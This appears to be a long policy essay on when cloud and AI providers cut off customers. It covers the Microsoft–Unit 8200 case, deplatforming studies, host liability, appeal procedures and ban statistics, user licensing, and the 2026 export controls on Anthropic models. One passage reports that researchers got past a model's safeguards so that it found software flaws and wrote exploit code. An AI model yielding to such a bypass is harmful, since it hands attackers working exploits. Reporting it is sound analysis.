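In May 2025 Microsoft (2025) said that two reviews had found no evidence that the Israeli military had broken its terms or used its technology to harm people in Gaza. On 6 August the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a reprint of a later Guardian article, reports that the collection held up to 8,000 terabytes and was stored in a data centre in the Netherlands.

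Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September Brad Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services because it does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

This was a much narrower step than AWS's suspension of Parler. Microsoft switched off particular subscriptions, kept supplying the Israeli government with cybersecurity services, and gave the ministry a chance to show that its use was within the rules. The case also shows how little a cloud company may know about what its customers do with its services. The investigators never opened the stored files, because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy. They worked from financial statements, internal messages and figures on how much storage the ministry used. Smith thanked the Guardian because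 its sources had information that Microsoft could not look at itself.

The first two reviews therefore had little chance of finding the problem. Some Microsoft staff may also have known more than headquarters did. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) cites an Israeli newspaper's report that the company examined whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open about the ministry's use of its systems. The subsidiary's head left in 2026. That June, in its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft promised closer checks before it signs national-security contracts and announced a channel for employees to report misuse anonymously.

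Sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, weeks before Microsoft acted, and planned to transfer them to AWS. Straight Arrow's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli surveillance use of its tech* reports that an Israeli official told CNN the decision had not impaired the military's operations. An official would have reason to say this even if it were untrue, but a customer who can move 8,000 terabytes in a few days is hard to stop by closing an account.

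### What cut-offs do to traffic and harm

*No Easy Way Out* (2023), by Anh Vu, Alice Hutchings and Ross Anderson of Cambridge University, is the best study of a single site. It followed the forum Kiwi Farms after Cloudflare and several other companies dropped it. The forum suffered outages for several weeks, and some of its users moved to Telegram. Then the campaign lost momentum and users came back. Activity, active users and traffic all ended up at about half their earlier level. The researchers regard this as a failure because the forum and its content survived. Half the activity might still be an improvement for the people the forum targeted, although nobody knows whether harassment fell by the same amount.

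*Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) uses Americans' browsing records to compare active Parler users with similar people. While Parler was down, the probability that its users visited other fringe networks on a given day rose by 10.9 percentage points on desktop computers and 15.9 on phones. Their total activity on fringe sites, including Parler, did not fall.

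The substitution model may explain why the two results differ, since Parler's users could easily find similar networks, whereas Kiwi Farms had an archive and a community that were harder to replace. Neither study measured violence, so neither shows whether the cut-offs by AWS or Cloudflare prevented an attack.

Cutting off one customer can also encourage demands to cut off others. Prince and Starzak say that after Cloudflare dropped the Daily Stormer and 8chan, there was a large increase in authoritarian governments asking it to drop human rights organisations, often quoting its own justifications. They give no figures, and Cloudflare has an interest in making such requests sound alarming. The claim is still plausible, because a government would naturally cite a precedent if it had one.

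### Why neutrality might increase towards the network

Cloudflare is now more reluctant to restrict a service the closer that service is to the basic workings of the internet. It may remove malware, illegal material and much else that it considers harmful from its own servers, but it tries to do so narrowly, so that a whole shopping platform does not lose its hosting because one merchant breaks the rules. It withdraws security services from customers under sanctions and from material that is illegal in the United States, and it follows foreign court orders only in the country concerned. It is most reluctant to block names in the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use, because it cannot easily block a name there for one country without blocking it for all.

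This order makes sense because a host can delete one file, whereas a company lower down often has to choose between cutting off the whole site and doing nothing. The company that runs a forum also knows most about what happens on it. Cloudflare's *Our approach to abuse* notes that American and European laws already treat companies that host material differently from those that merely pass it along.

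Prince and Starzak compare ending a website's protection against cyberattacks with a fire brigade ignoring fires in the homes of bad people. In 2017 hackers asked Cloudflare to drop the Daily Stormer so that they could knock it offline. If Cloudflare had agreed for that reason, it would have let criminals carry out the punishment. But the comparison is weaker when people use the protected site to plan attacks on others, because a fire brigade does not normally help arsonists keep operating.

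Critics reply that sometimes only the infrastructure company is able and willing to act. The operators of 8chan would not moderate it, and the company that protected it next served customers other companies had rejected. Cloudflare itself wrote in 2019 that the law might have to move enforcement to companies further down the chain for sites designed to be lawless. In *Too big to care* (2024), the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus urged Cloudflare to review its abuse policies. The Counter Extremism Project objected in *Cloudflare's Inconsistent Standards* that Cloudflare had publicly dropped only two sites by August 2019.

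The strongest evidence for an exception is the Kiwi Farms case, in which Cloudflare abandoned its new policy after three days. An infrastructure company that sincerely believes someone is about to die should not have to wait for a court. Cloudflare wanted a way for companies to get a quick decision from legal authorities in such emergencies, and said that none existed. Without such a process, whether a company stays neutral depends on how much pressure its chief executive can withstand.

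A company's layer is only a rough guide to whether it should cut off a customer. How narrowly the company can act and whether the customer can go elsewhere matter more. Although AWS is a host, it could not remove Parler's violent posts without shutting down the site. A cut-off by a small cloud company does little good or damage because the customer can easily replace it. If every alternative also refuses, a cut-off can destroy a business, whether it is honest or harmful.

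### Dropping content or dropping a competitor

AWS had no social network competing with Parler, which made its safety reason for cutting off Parler easier to believe, though Parler suspected that AWS was protecting Twitter. By contrast, Twitter suspended its competitor Mastodon's account in December 2022 and blocked links to Mastodon as "potentially harmful", which Sitaraman calls straightforwardly anticompetitive.

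Carriers historically had to serve other carriers on ordinary terms, with an exception for customers who needed special treatment. In the *Express Cases* (1886) the US Supreme Court held that railways did not have to give parcel companies the extra space and arrangements their business required. Some railways had set up their own parcel companies, so the exception also let them keep out competitors. A cloud company that wants chips for its own models could make the same argument against an AI developer that needs thousands of linked chips for months.

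Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to AI developers and also sell their own AI models, so a developer refused service on safety grounds could ask whether the company applies the same safety requirements to its own models.

Imposing conditions on a customer can be better than cutting it off. In 2021 Mastercard told adult websites that they could keep taking card payments only if they adopted procedures against child abuse, trafficking and breaches of privacy. Sitaraman compares this to the old rule that let carriers require safe packing. A cloud company could likewise require an AI customer to filter dangerous requests and respond to abuse reports, as long as it imposed the same conditions on similar customers.

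### What an AI host can know

Suppose a startup runs an open-weight model on 64 rented chips and sells a security scanner to 500 customers, one of which is a gang that intends to extort a hospital. The cloud company sees the startup's name, its payments and that the chips are in use. It might guess from the pattern of activity whether the startup is training a model or answering customers, but the gang's requests look like everyone else's. Some chips can also encrypt data while they process it, which would keep the cloud company from reading the requests even if it tried.

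The know-your-customer (KYC) proposals would help the cloud company identify the startup but not the gang, because the gang is the startup's customer. Only the startup can ban the gang without shutting out the startup's other 499 customers, so the cloud company should normally go to the startup first.

A company that hosts other people's models can test whether they give instructions for making weapons, without reading any customer's messages. Microsoft could not check Unit 8200's recordings this way, because inspecting them would have meant reading private files. If the host also runs the model for users, it could monitor their prompts much as a hosted-model provider does, unless it has promised not to. Tests of the model would still miss dangers that appear only when someone adds tools or further training.

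### Whether hosts should answer for a tenant's model

The US Supreme Court was reluctant to blame a general service for its users' crimes in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack sued social media companies for hosting the group's videos, but the justices unanimously found that this did not amount to helping the attack. They noted that the claim would have been stronger if the companies had an independent duty to remove the material. Sitaraman thinks common-carrier law may impose such a duty, since courts have held carriers negligent for failing to exclude people likely to injure others.

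Holding hosts strictly liable would give them a reason to watch every customer and drop any that looked risky. California's highest court declined to give landlords a similar incentive in *Castaneda v. Olsher* (2007), a case about a shooting at a mobile-home park. The court reasoned that if landlords had to keep out suspected gang members, they would refuse families because of their ethnicity, their clothes or their teenage sons. Strict liability would give cloud companies a reason to drop small AI laboratories, just as banks have a reason to drop money transmitters.

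Complete immunity would also be a mistake, because it would protect a company that knowingly keeps renting servers to a ransomware seller. European law offers a workable middle course for illegal material. A host is not liable for material it does not know about, but it loses that protection if it learns of the material and fails to act promptly. For AI, the hard part is deciding what counts as knowing. A single complaint that a model will discuss pathogens should not be enough, but test results that the host can reproduce should be. A company that only rents out chips would seldom have such results, so it would be liable for a tenant's model much less often than a company that hosts the model.

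An AI developer cut off by its hosting company could lose months of work if the host deleted the model parameters and training data stored on its machines. The legal scholar Danielle D'Onfro argues that the law of bailment, which governs people who hold others' belongings, should apply to data in the cloud. A court that agreed could hold a host liable for deleting a developer's files, even if the host had been right to stop running the model.

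## Notice, reasons and appeal when access is denied or ended

An AI developer that loses its hosting, or a security firm that loses its Claude account, needs to know what the provider thinks it did and who can reconsider the decision. A legal right to service is hard to use if the customer does not know which accusation to answer.

Sitaraman separates the measures carriers and utilities have used before excluding someone, such as general rules and notice, from those that come afterwards, such as a chance to contest the decision. A full procedure has about seven parts, and some conflict with safety much more than others.

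| Part | What it does for an honest customer | Where it conflicts with safety |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules | Show what to avoid | Exact thresholds show an abuser how to stay below them |
| Warning | Gives time to stop or explain | Gives an attacker time to finish |
| Reasons | Let the customer answer the real accusation | Can reveal what gave an abuser away |
| Hearing | Brings out facts the provider could not see | Little, if it can follow a suspension |
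| Independent decider | Catches mistakes the first reviewer would defend | Outsiders may have to read dangerous material |
| Speed | Limits the cost of a mistake | Hurried reviewers may readmit a dangerous user |
| Reinstatement | Returns the account and its data | Considerable, if the first decision was right |

Warnings and reasons cause most of the problems. A provider can safely warn a customer who has shared a password with a colleague, but a customer who is halfway through breaking into a network could use a day's warning to finish. A provider can give useful reasons without giving complete ones, as the rules on banks' suspicious-activity reports show.

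### Mail, telephones and electricity

Under *Hoover v. McChesney*, the 1897 lottery case, the Post Office could block fraudulent letters but needed due process to stop all of a person's mail. On that reasoning, a company owes a customer less procedure when it blocks one kind of request than when it closes the whole account. In *Huffman v. Marcy Mutual Telephone Co.* (1909), Iowa's highest court held that a telephone company had to warn a subscriber before disconnecting the line.

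The US Supreme Court went further in *Memphis Light, Gas & Water Division v. Craft* (1978). Willie and Mary Craft had moved into a house with two sets of gas and electricity meters, and the city's utility sent them two bills. It cut off their service five times while they tried to sort this out. The utility's final notices told them when the service would end but not how to dispute a bill. The Court held that the utility had to tell customers how to dispute their bills. Before cutting off service, it also had to let them talk to an employee with the power to correct a mistake, though it did not have to hold anything like a trial.

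Courts have not always required a hearing. In *Occhino v. Northwestern Bell Telephone Co.* (1982), a federal appeals court upheld a telephone company's decision to end a customer's service without one. It is also easiest to require a hearing before cutoff in billing disputes like the Crafts', because the utility risks only a little more unpaid electricity by waiting.

### Why constitutional due process does not bind AI companies

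The Crafts had a constitutional claim because the city owned the utility. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments forbid the federal and state governments to take away liberty or property without due process of law, but they do not restrict private companies. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison Co.* (1974), Catherine Jackson claimed that a private electricity company in Pennsylvania owed her notice and a hearing before disconnecting her for not paying. The Supreme Court rejected her claim, even though the state regulated the company heavily and might have given it a monopoly.

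A private company's decision counts as the government's only in special circumstances, such as when officials coerced the company into it or when the company is doing a job that traditionally only governments do, like running elections. Selling access to a language model is not such a job, so customers have no constitutional right to a hearing when OpenAI or Anthropic closes their accounts.

Sometimes a court orders a company to cut off a user's access. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), a post on a legal blog, describes *Doe v. OpenAI*, in which a woman alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to stalk and threaten her. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's accounts suspended until a hearing on 6 May. The man was not a party to the case, and the judge apparently did not discuss his right to free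 speech. OpenAI objected that shutting someone out of ChatGPT for every purpose was too broad. Eugene Volokh, the law professor who wrote the post, said that OpenAI could have banned the man on its own initiative without any First Amendment problem, but that a court order raised serious ones.

### What contracts and consumer law require

A banned customer's main protection is therefore the contract, which the provider writes. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an outside analysis, finds that the policy does not promise customers prior warning, time to fix the problem or an appeal. Anthropic does offer appeals, but a customer would have trouble insisting on one because the contract does not guarantee it.

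No court seems to have decided a lawsuit by a banned chatbot user, and social media cases suggest that one would be difficult to win in the United States. Goldman's *Suspended Twitter User Loses Lawsuit Due to Section 230* describes *Ryan v. X*, in which a suspended user sued for breach of contract. The court held that Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability as publishers of other people's material, barred the claim because X had suspended him in its role as a publisher. An AI company could try the same defence, but it would fit less well, because a chatbot provider that bans someone for private prompts has not published those prompts.

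European consumers have more protection, since under EU law a contract term may be unfair if it lets a company end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice, unless the company has serious grounds. In 2021 Germany's Federal Court of Justice struck down parts of Facebook's terms because they did not commit the company to a fair procedure. Facebook had to tell users before suspending their accounts, give the reason and let them reply, apart from a few exceptions that its terms would have to spell out. A court might ask less of a chatbot provider, since losing ChatGPT does not shut someone out of public debate as losing Facebook can. The ruling still shows that contract law can require a company to hear the customer first, with exceptions for emergencies.

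EU data protection law also gives people a right to human review of fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeals court applied this right to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed, finding that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic role in the closures.

### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online services that handle users' material, contains the most detailed procedure. A company that hosts such material must give a statement of reasons when it restricts or closes an account because the material is illegal or breaks its terms. The statement must give the facts the company relied on, any use of automation, the rule it applied and the ways to challenge the decision. The company can send the statement at the moment of suspension, so the duty gives an attacker no extra time.

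Online platforms, the hosts that spread users' material to the public, must also offer a free complaint system for at least six months after a decision, and may not decide complaints by software alone. A user who loses can go to an outside dispute body, but its decision does not bind the platform. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals*, calculates that the very large platforms that disclosed outcomes fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1 per cent of the complaints they decided in the second half of 2025 (17.7 million of 45.3 million). TikTok, Meta and Google account for most of these, and the companies compiled the figures themselves.

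The outside bodies depend on platforms' cooperation. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) says that some platforms do not share the posts it needs to review, and that platforms keep the bodies "Europe's best-kept secret". An AI company would have a better reason to withhold evidence about a pathogen, but it could still show that evidence to a reviewer who had agreed to keep it confidential.

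The DSA's drafters did not have chatbots in mind. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT, its search function, the customised chatbots that users publish, a developer forum and the Sora video generator. It does not list the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. The letter mentions complaints and outside disputes, but says users can challenge only "certain" decisions. In its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), Anthropic accepts that the act covers some features of Claude.ai, but the report does not mention the company's API.

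On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the first such designation for an AI chatbot (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The deadline for complying is January 2027 (Slaughter and May, 2026, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports about 185.6 million for ChatGPT search.

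The new duties include risk assessments, independent audits and data access for researchers. They don't give banned users a right to appeal, because the complaint system is part of the rules for platforms. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) adds that the designation is based on search, and that nobody yet knows how much of ordinary chat it will cover.

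### Rules for business users and what each law reaches

A separate EU law from 2019, the Platform-to-Business Regulation, protects companies that sell to consumers through online marketplaces. A marketplace that plans to drop a seller must normally give 30 days' notice and its reasons, with exceptions for legal obligations and repeated breaches. It must also have a complaint system, unless it is a small company. According to BDK Advokati's *P2B Regulation has teeth* (2026), regulators began using the law in earnest only recently. Italy's regulator ordered the marketplace Refurbed to change its terms in November 2025, and Booking amended its terms in January 2026 to meet a French deadline.

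The regulation would help a business that sells through a chatbot's app directory but not the three-person security firm, which buys a model's answers and sells its own reports. It may also be repealed. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists its repeal among the Commission's plans for simplifying digital law. Tar (2026), in *EU lawmakers seek to preserve data rules, oppose repeal of business regulation*, reported in June that Parliament's legal affairs committee opposed repeal. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, points out that the Digital Markets Act borrows definitions from the regulation, so legislators would have to amend that act too. Negotiations were continuing in October, according to BILL's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*.

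| Account | DSA statement of reasons | DSA complaints and outside bodies | Platform-to-Business Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | For features that host users' material; unsettled for private chat | For features that publish users' material | Perhaps, for businesses selling through the chatbot |
| Model API | Unsettled | Probably not | No |
| Cloud | Yes, if the host objects to the customer's material | Generally not | No |

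These laws leave out two kinds of customer common in AI. The DSA's duty to give reasons depends on what users upload or write, so it would not cover a Singapore firm that Anthropic excludes for its Chinese ownership. All the rules also concern existing customers, so someone whose application to a trusted-access programme fails has only the provider's own criteria to rely on.

### How AI companies handle bans and appeals

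Anthropic lets a banned user appeal by logging in to the closed account and filling out a form. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* says banned users can usually still export their data, although Anthropic may restrict this depending on the violation. Members of an organisation on hold can ask for a review. API customers may get warnings based on the pattern of violations across the whole account. Anthropic sets no deadline for answering appeals and says replies are slower than normal.

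OpenAI includes an appeal link in its deactivation notice, has a separate form for people who cannot open the email, and promises a review "as promptly as possible". It warns users before deactivating their accounts for some kinds of violation, and may temporarily suspend an account if it suspects that somebody has broken into it. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), the company "may" tell users the details of a decision and the reasons for it. Google's users appeal by following the instructions in the restriction notice, and a ban from its Gemini chatbot can sometimes affect the user's whole Google account, according to the Vietnamese news article *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản*.

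The same article describes a security researcher, known online as log4j, who had published posts about taking control of his Samsung television. OpenAI closed his account for "Cyber Abuse". He said he had not used OpenAI's products to look for flaws or exploit them, and by 28 October the company had not confirmed what activity had caused the ban. A category like that gives an honest user almost no information, so he can only deny everything. If he knew the dates of the suspicious requests, he could say that he was asleep, or that the requests were about his own television.

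Anthropic has published the more useful figures, first in *Platform Security* (2025) and then in *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and its January and July 2026 editions. The appeal figures for late 2025 come from a copy on a campaign site, No AI Lockout's *Public Data*.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
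| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Bans rose almost eightfold in half a year, and appeals became about three times as likely to succeed. Anthropic's detection may have become less careful as it expanded, or its reviewers may have become more generous. These figures are not enough to determine how many bans were wrong. If the 10.6 per cent success rate for appeals applied to all 11.4 million bans, about 1.2 million would have been mistakes. The real number is probably much lower, because people who open accounts in bulk for spam or fraud seldom appeal. But it could easily exceed the 42,000 bans overturned on appeal, since some honest users give up and some appeals are wrongly rejected. Anthropic could narrow the range by re-examining a random sample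 of bans, including those nobody appealed.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives numbers for government data requests and child-safety reports but no totals for bans, appeals or reversals.

### Mistakes in both directions

In April 2026 Anthropic cut off more than 60 accounts belonging to Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning* quotes the notice, which said that automated systems had detected many signals of a violation and that Anthropic's team had checked them. The notice did not say which rule Belo was accused of breaking. Belo's technology chief, Pato Molina, complained on X and later announced that Anthropic had restored access, apparently after a false positive that the human review had not caught. Molina credited the public complaint for the reversal, but a small firm without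 an audience could not rely on one.

OpenAI made mistakes on a larger scale in June. On 5 June it suspended some users by accident and restored them within three hours, according to Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a copy of the company's status notice. Users reported another wave on 25 June. In *Account Deactivated*, on OpenAI's forum, rvarella asked why appeals were failing, and the company's support staff confirmed that a fault had closed some accounts incorrectly. *Pro account incorrectly deactivated in the June 25 incident* describes a standard rejection, received on 30 June, saying that OpenAI would consider no more requests. According to *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, OpenAI restored the people who had waited, while those who had appealed early were stuck with their rejections. If these users' reports are right, some people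 who appealed would have been better off not appealing.

*Doe v. OpenAI* suggests that a provider can also err by restoring an account. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports the woman's allegation that an automated system closed the man's account in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons". A member of the safety team reviewed it the next day and called the suspension a mistake, although the chat logs allegedly named people he was targeting. The court papers that Volokh quotes say OpenAI first upheld the ban on appeal, then restored the account and apologised. Police arrested the man in January 2026 on four felony counts, including communicating a bomb threat. OpenAI may dispute parts of this, but the case shows why a provider should not judge an appeal only by whether the original label was correct, since the account may show a different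 danger, such as stalking.

### Suspending first and hearing the user afterwards

The Supreme Court has allowed the government to act before holding a hearing when delay is dangerous. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), regulators had suspended a bank president after a grand jury charged him with a crime. The law entitled him to a hearing within 30 days of requesting one and a decision within 60 days of the hearing. The justices unanimously upheld this procedure. A private AI provider does not have to meet this standard, but it could adopt a similar rule under which the customer loses access immediately and the provider must decide the case quickly.

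The speed of the review affects how much evidence the provider should need. Suppose a dangerous customer who kept access during the inquiry would do $500,000 of harm, almost all of it on the first day, and that an honest business loses $1,000 for each day without its account. Suspending first is worthwhile if the chance that the customer is dangerous exceeds:

Honest customer's loss ÷ (honest customer's loss + harm prevented)

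In this invented example, the threshold is about 1 in 250 (2,000 ÷ 502,000) if the review takes two days and about 1 in 18 (30,000 ÷ 530,000) if it takes 30 days. Because the threshold rises with the length of the review, a provider that answers appeals slowly should suspend fewer people.

Suppose the three-person security firm has an ordinary account with the provider. At nine on Monday morning, the provider's filters flag the account because someone logged in from a country new to the account and spent the night asking how to combine several flaws in the hospital's software into one attack. The user could be a tester on a business trip, a thief with the firm's password, or a gang that set up the firm as a front. The provider cannot tell which, so it suspends the account but keeps the firm's files.

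A few minutes later, the provider emails the firm. It states the rule, the times and subject of the requests, and the unfamiliar login, and asks for proof that the hospital agreed to the work. It leaves out which words or patterns set off the filter, so a thief who read the email would learn only what he already knew he had done. The provider also phones the number it has on file, in case a thief answers the email.

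That afternoon the firm sends its contract and says that a tester was working from a hotel abroad. An employee of the provider who had no part in the suspension rings the hospital on the number listed on its own website, in case the contract is forged. The hospital confirms the job. By Tuesday morning the firm has its account back, with a credit for the lost day and a note clearing its record. The provider still declines to write the attack code until the firm joins a trusted-access programme, as it would for any unvetted account.

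If the hospital had never heard of the firm, the provider would turn the suspension into a ban and probably tell the hospital and the police. It would explain the ban to the firm, perhaps after a short delay if the police asked for one, and let the firm appeal to someone outside the provider. For the most serious suspicions, such as a biological weapon, the provider could require two reviewers to agree before restoring an account. An honest biologist might wait an extra day, which seems acceptable given the harm a mistaken reinstatement could do.

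Reviewing every case like this would take a lot of staff. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, or about 2,200 a day. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take roughly 70 people working eight hours a day, seven days a week. The hospital's case would take longer than 15 minutes. A company could put paying businesses and people with plausible documents at the front of the queue, but ordinary users would then wait longest, and they are the least able to get a mistake noticed on X.

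## Public licensing of users and government control of access lists

Users who appeal to Anthropic or OpenAI are asking the company to overrule its own decision. Under user licensing, a public body would decide who gets access. It would publish the conditions for using a dangerous capability, check each applicant and issue permits. Every provider selling the capability would then have to serve all permit holders on the same terms.

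The three-person security firm would apply once. An agency would check its testers' criminal records and certificates and the security of its computers, then license it to write attack code for clients who had agreed to the work. Any provider selling that capability would have to sell it to the firm at the posted price, even if the provider also sold a competing scanner. The provider could still refuse requests that no licence allows, such as help with extortion, and could suspend an account that a thief seemed to be using. It could no longer refuse the firm for being too small or a competitor.

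American agencies already license people who handle drugs, pathogens and explosives, but rules that make suppliers serve the licence holders are much rarer.

### Licences for drugs, pathogens and explosives

| | Controlled drugs | Dangerous pathogens and toxins | Explosives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) | Health or agriculture department, after an FBI check on each person | Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) |
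| Main criteria | State licence, record of obeying drug laws, the "public interest" | Legitimate purpose, secure laboratory, nobody in an excluded category | Aged 21 or over, no disqualifying record, safe storage |
| Time taken | Four to six weeks for a doctor | A month or more for the FBI check, longer for a new laboratory | Up to 90 days by law |
| After a refusal | Written grounds, hearing, federal appeals court | Written appeal to the department, then a court | Written grounds, hearing, federal appeals court |

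About two million people and businesses hold a DEA registration under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970. The agency must register a doctor who has a state licence unless doing so would be "inconsistent with the public interest". Congress listed five factors for it to consider, including drug convictions and the state medical board's recommendation. The fifth, any other conduct that may threaten public health and safety, gives officials some latitude.

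A scientist who wants to study heroin must also submit a research plan. The regulations give the DEA seven days to pass the plan to the health department, the department 21 days to judge it, and the DEA ten more to issue the registration, for a total of 38 days. If a registered doctor poses an imminent danger, the DEA can suspend the registration immediately and hold the hearing afterwards.

An agency can publish an application procedure and still take years to approve anyone. In 2016 the DEA invited applications to grow cannabis for research. The University of Mississippi had been the only approved grower since 1968, and the agency did not begin approving others until 2021.

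The pathogen rules date mostly from 2002, after someone mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists. A laboratory must register, pass an inspection and appoint an official who answers for its compliance, and the FBI checks everyone who will handle the material. The law lists the people it excludes, such as convicted felons and unlawful drug users. It excludes people by nationality only if they are citizens of a country that the United States lists as a sponsor of terrorism and are not permanent residents. Applicants who are refused have 180 days to appeal in writing, but a court reviewing the case may consider secret evidence they never see.

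ATF has the least discretion. Under the explosives statute, it "shall" issue a permit to an applicant who meets the listed conditions, so an official cannot refuse a demolition company merely out of dislike. That approach would suit attack code if legislators could agree on what makes a tester trustworthy. For work on pathogens, officials would probably need to judge the purpose of each project, as they do for heroin research.

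None of these laws makes anyone sell to a licence holder. After the three largest American drug distributors settled thousands of opioid lawsuits in 2022, they agreed to limit suspicious orders, and some registered pharmacies then had trouble getting medicines for patients with valid prescriptions. A distributor that fears another lawsuit has the same reason to cut off a pharmacy as a bank has to drop a money transmitter. Under the chlorine rulings, by contrast, a railway must carry the cargo of any shipper who follows the safety rules. A licensing law for AI would need to combine licensing with a similar duty to serve licence holders.

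A public licensing scheme for AI users would also have to work faster than the existing schemes. If open-weight models remain six or seven months behind the best hosted ones, a 90-day wait for a licence would use up almost half of that lead. The delay matters less if the licence covers a kind of work instead of a particular model. An AI licence that lasted three years, as explosives permits do, would cover many generations of models after a single wait.

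### The no-fly list

The no-fly list names people whom airlines may not carry to, from or within the United States. It had 16 names in September 2001 and about 81,000 in 2016, fewer than 1,000 of them Americans. An FBI-run centre decides who goes on it, largely on reasonable suspicion. Like banks, the officials have a stronger incentive to avoid missing a dangerous person than to avoid excluding an innocent one.

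In 2005 police at San Francisco airport arrested Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford University, because her name was on the US government's no-fly list. An FBI agent had misunderstood a form and ticked the wrong boxes. Ibrahim learned of the mistake almost nine years later, only after she had sued the government and taken the case to trial.

For more than a decade, the US government would not confirm to travellers that they were on the No Fly List. In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a federal judge in Oregon held that this denied listed Americans due process. The government then agreed to tell Americans whether they were on the list and to summarise the reasons when it thought doing so was safe. An appeals court accepted the new procedure in 2019.

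Some Muslim men alleged that FBI agents had kept them on the No Fly List for refusing to become informants. In *Tanzin v. Tanvir* (2020), the Supreme Court allowed them to seek damages from the agents, without deciding whether the allegation was true. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken a man off the list and argued that this ended his lawsuit. The Court unanimously disagreed, because the government had not shown that it would not put him back on it.

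Unlike a no-fly list, which bars only the people on it, a list of approved AI customers bars every company from using a restricted model until someone adds it. A company that the government leaves off the list may have no decision to challenge, because officials may never have considered it.

### Executive Order 14409 and the letter of 12 June

In the spring of 2026, the White House was already trying to influence which customers Anthropic served. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the White House opposed the company's plan to offer Mythos to 120 companies.

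On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

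The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. It also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a company that is not chosen could not sue under it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that developers could leave gaps by declining to take part.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June. On 12 June it received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get an export licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific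 details of the danger.

The department acted after the government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Their method made the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, attackers had plenty of substitutes and the suspension prevented very little harm.

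The letter applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. Checking each account would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that a company might have to control every internal tool, coding program and automated agent that sends requests to a restricted model. If an American bank builds Claude into its software, the person using it may be a Canadian on a work visa. The pathogen rules avoid this problem because they require each person to be checked before getting access.

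Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, came back first. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on it. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) put the number of partners at more than 100 companies and institutions. The government could approve Mythos 5's few users as a group, but not the general public using Fable 5.

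Commerce ended the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help with testing and a large allocation of computing power, although some of this continued existing work. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a fragile truce.

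### Is a model's answer an export?

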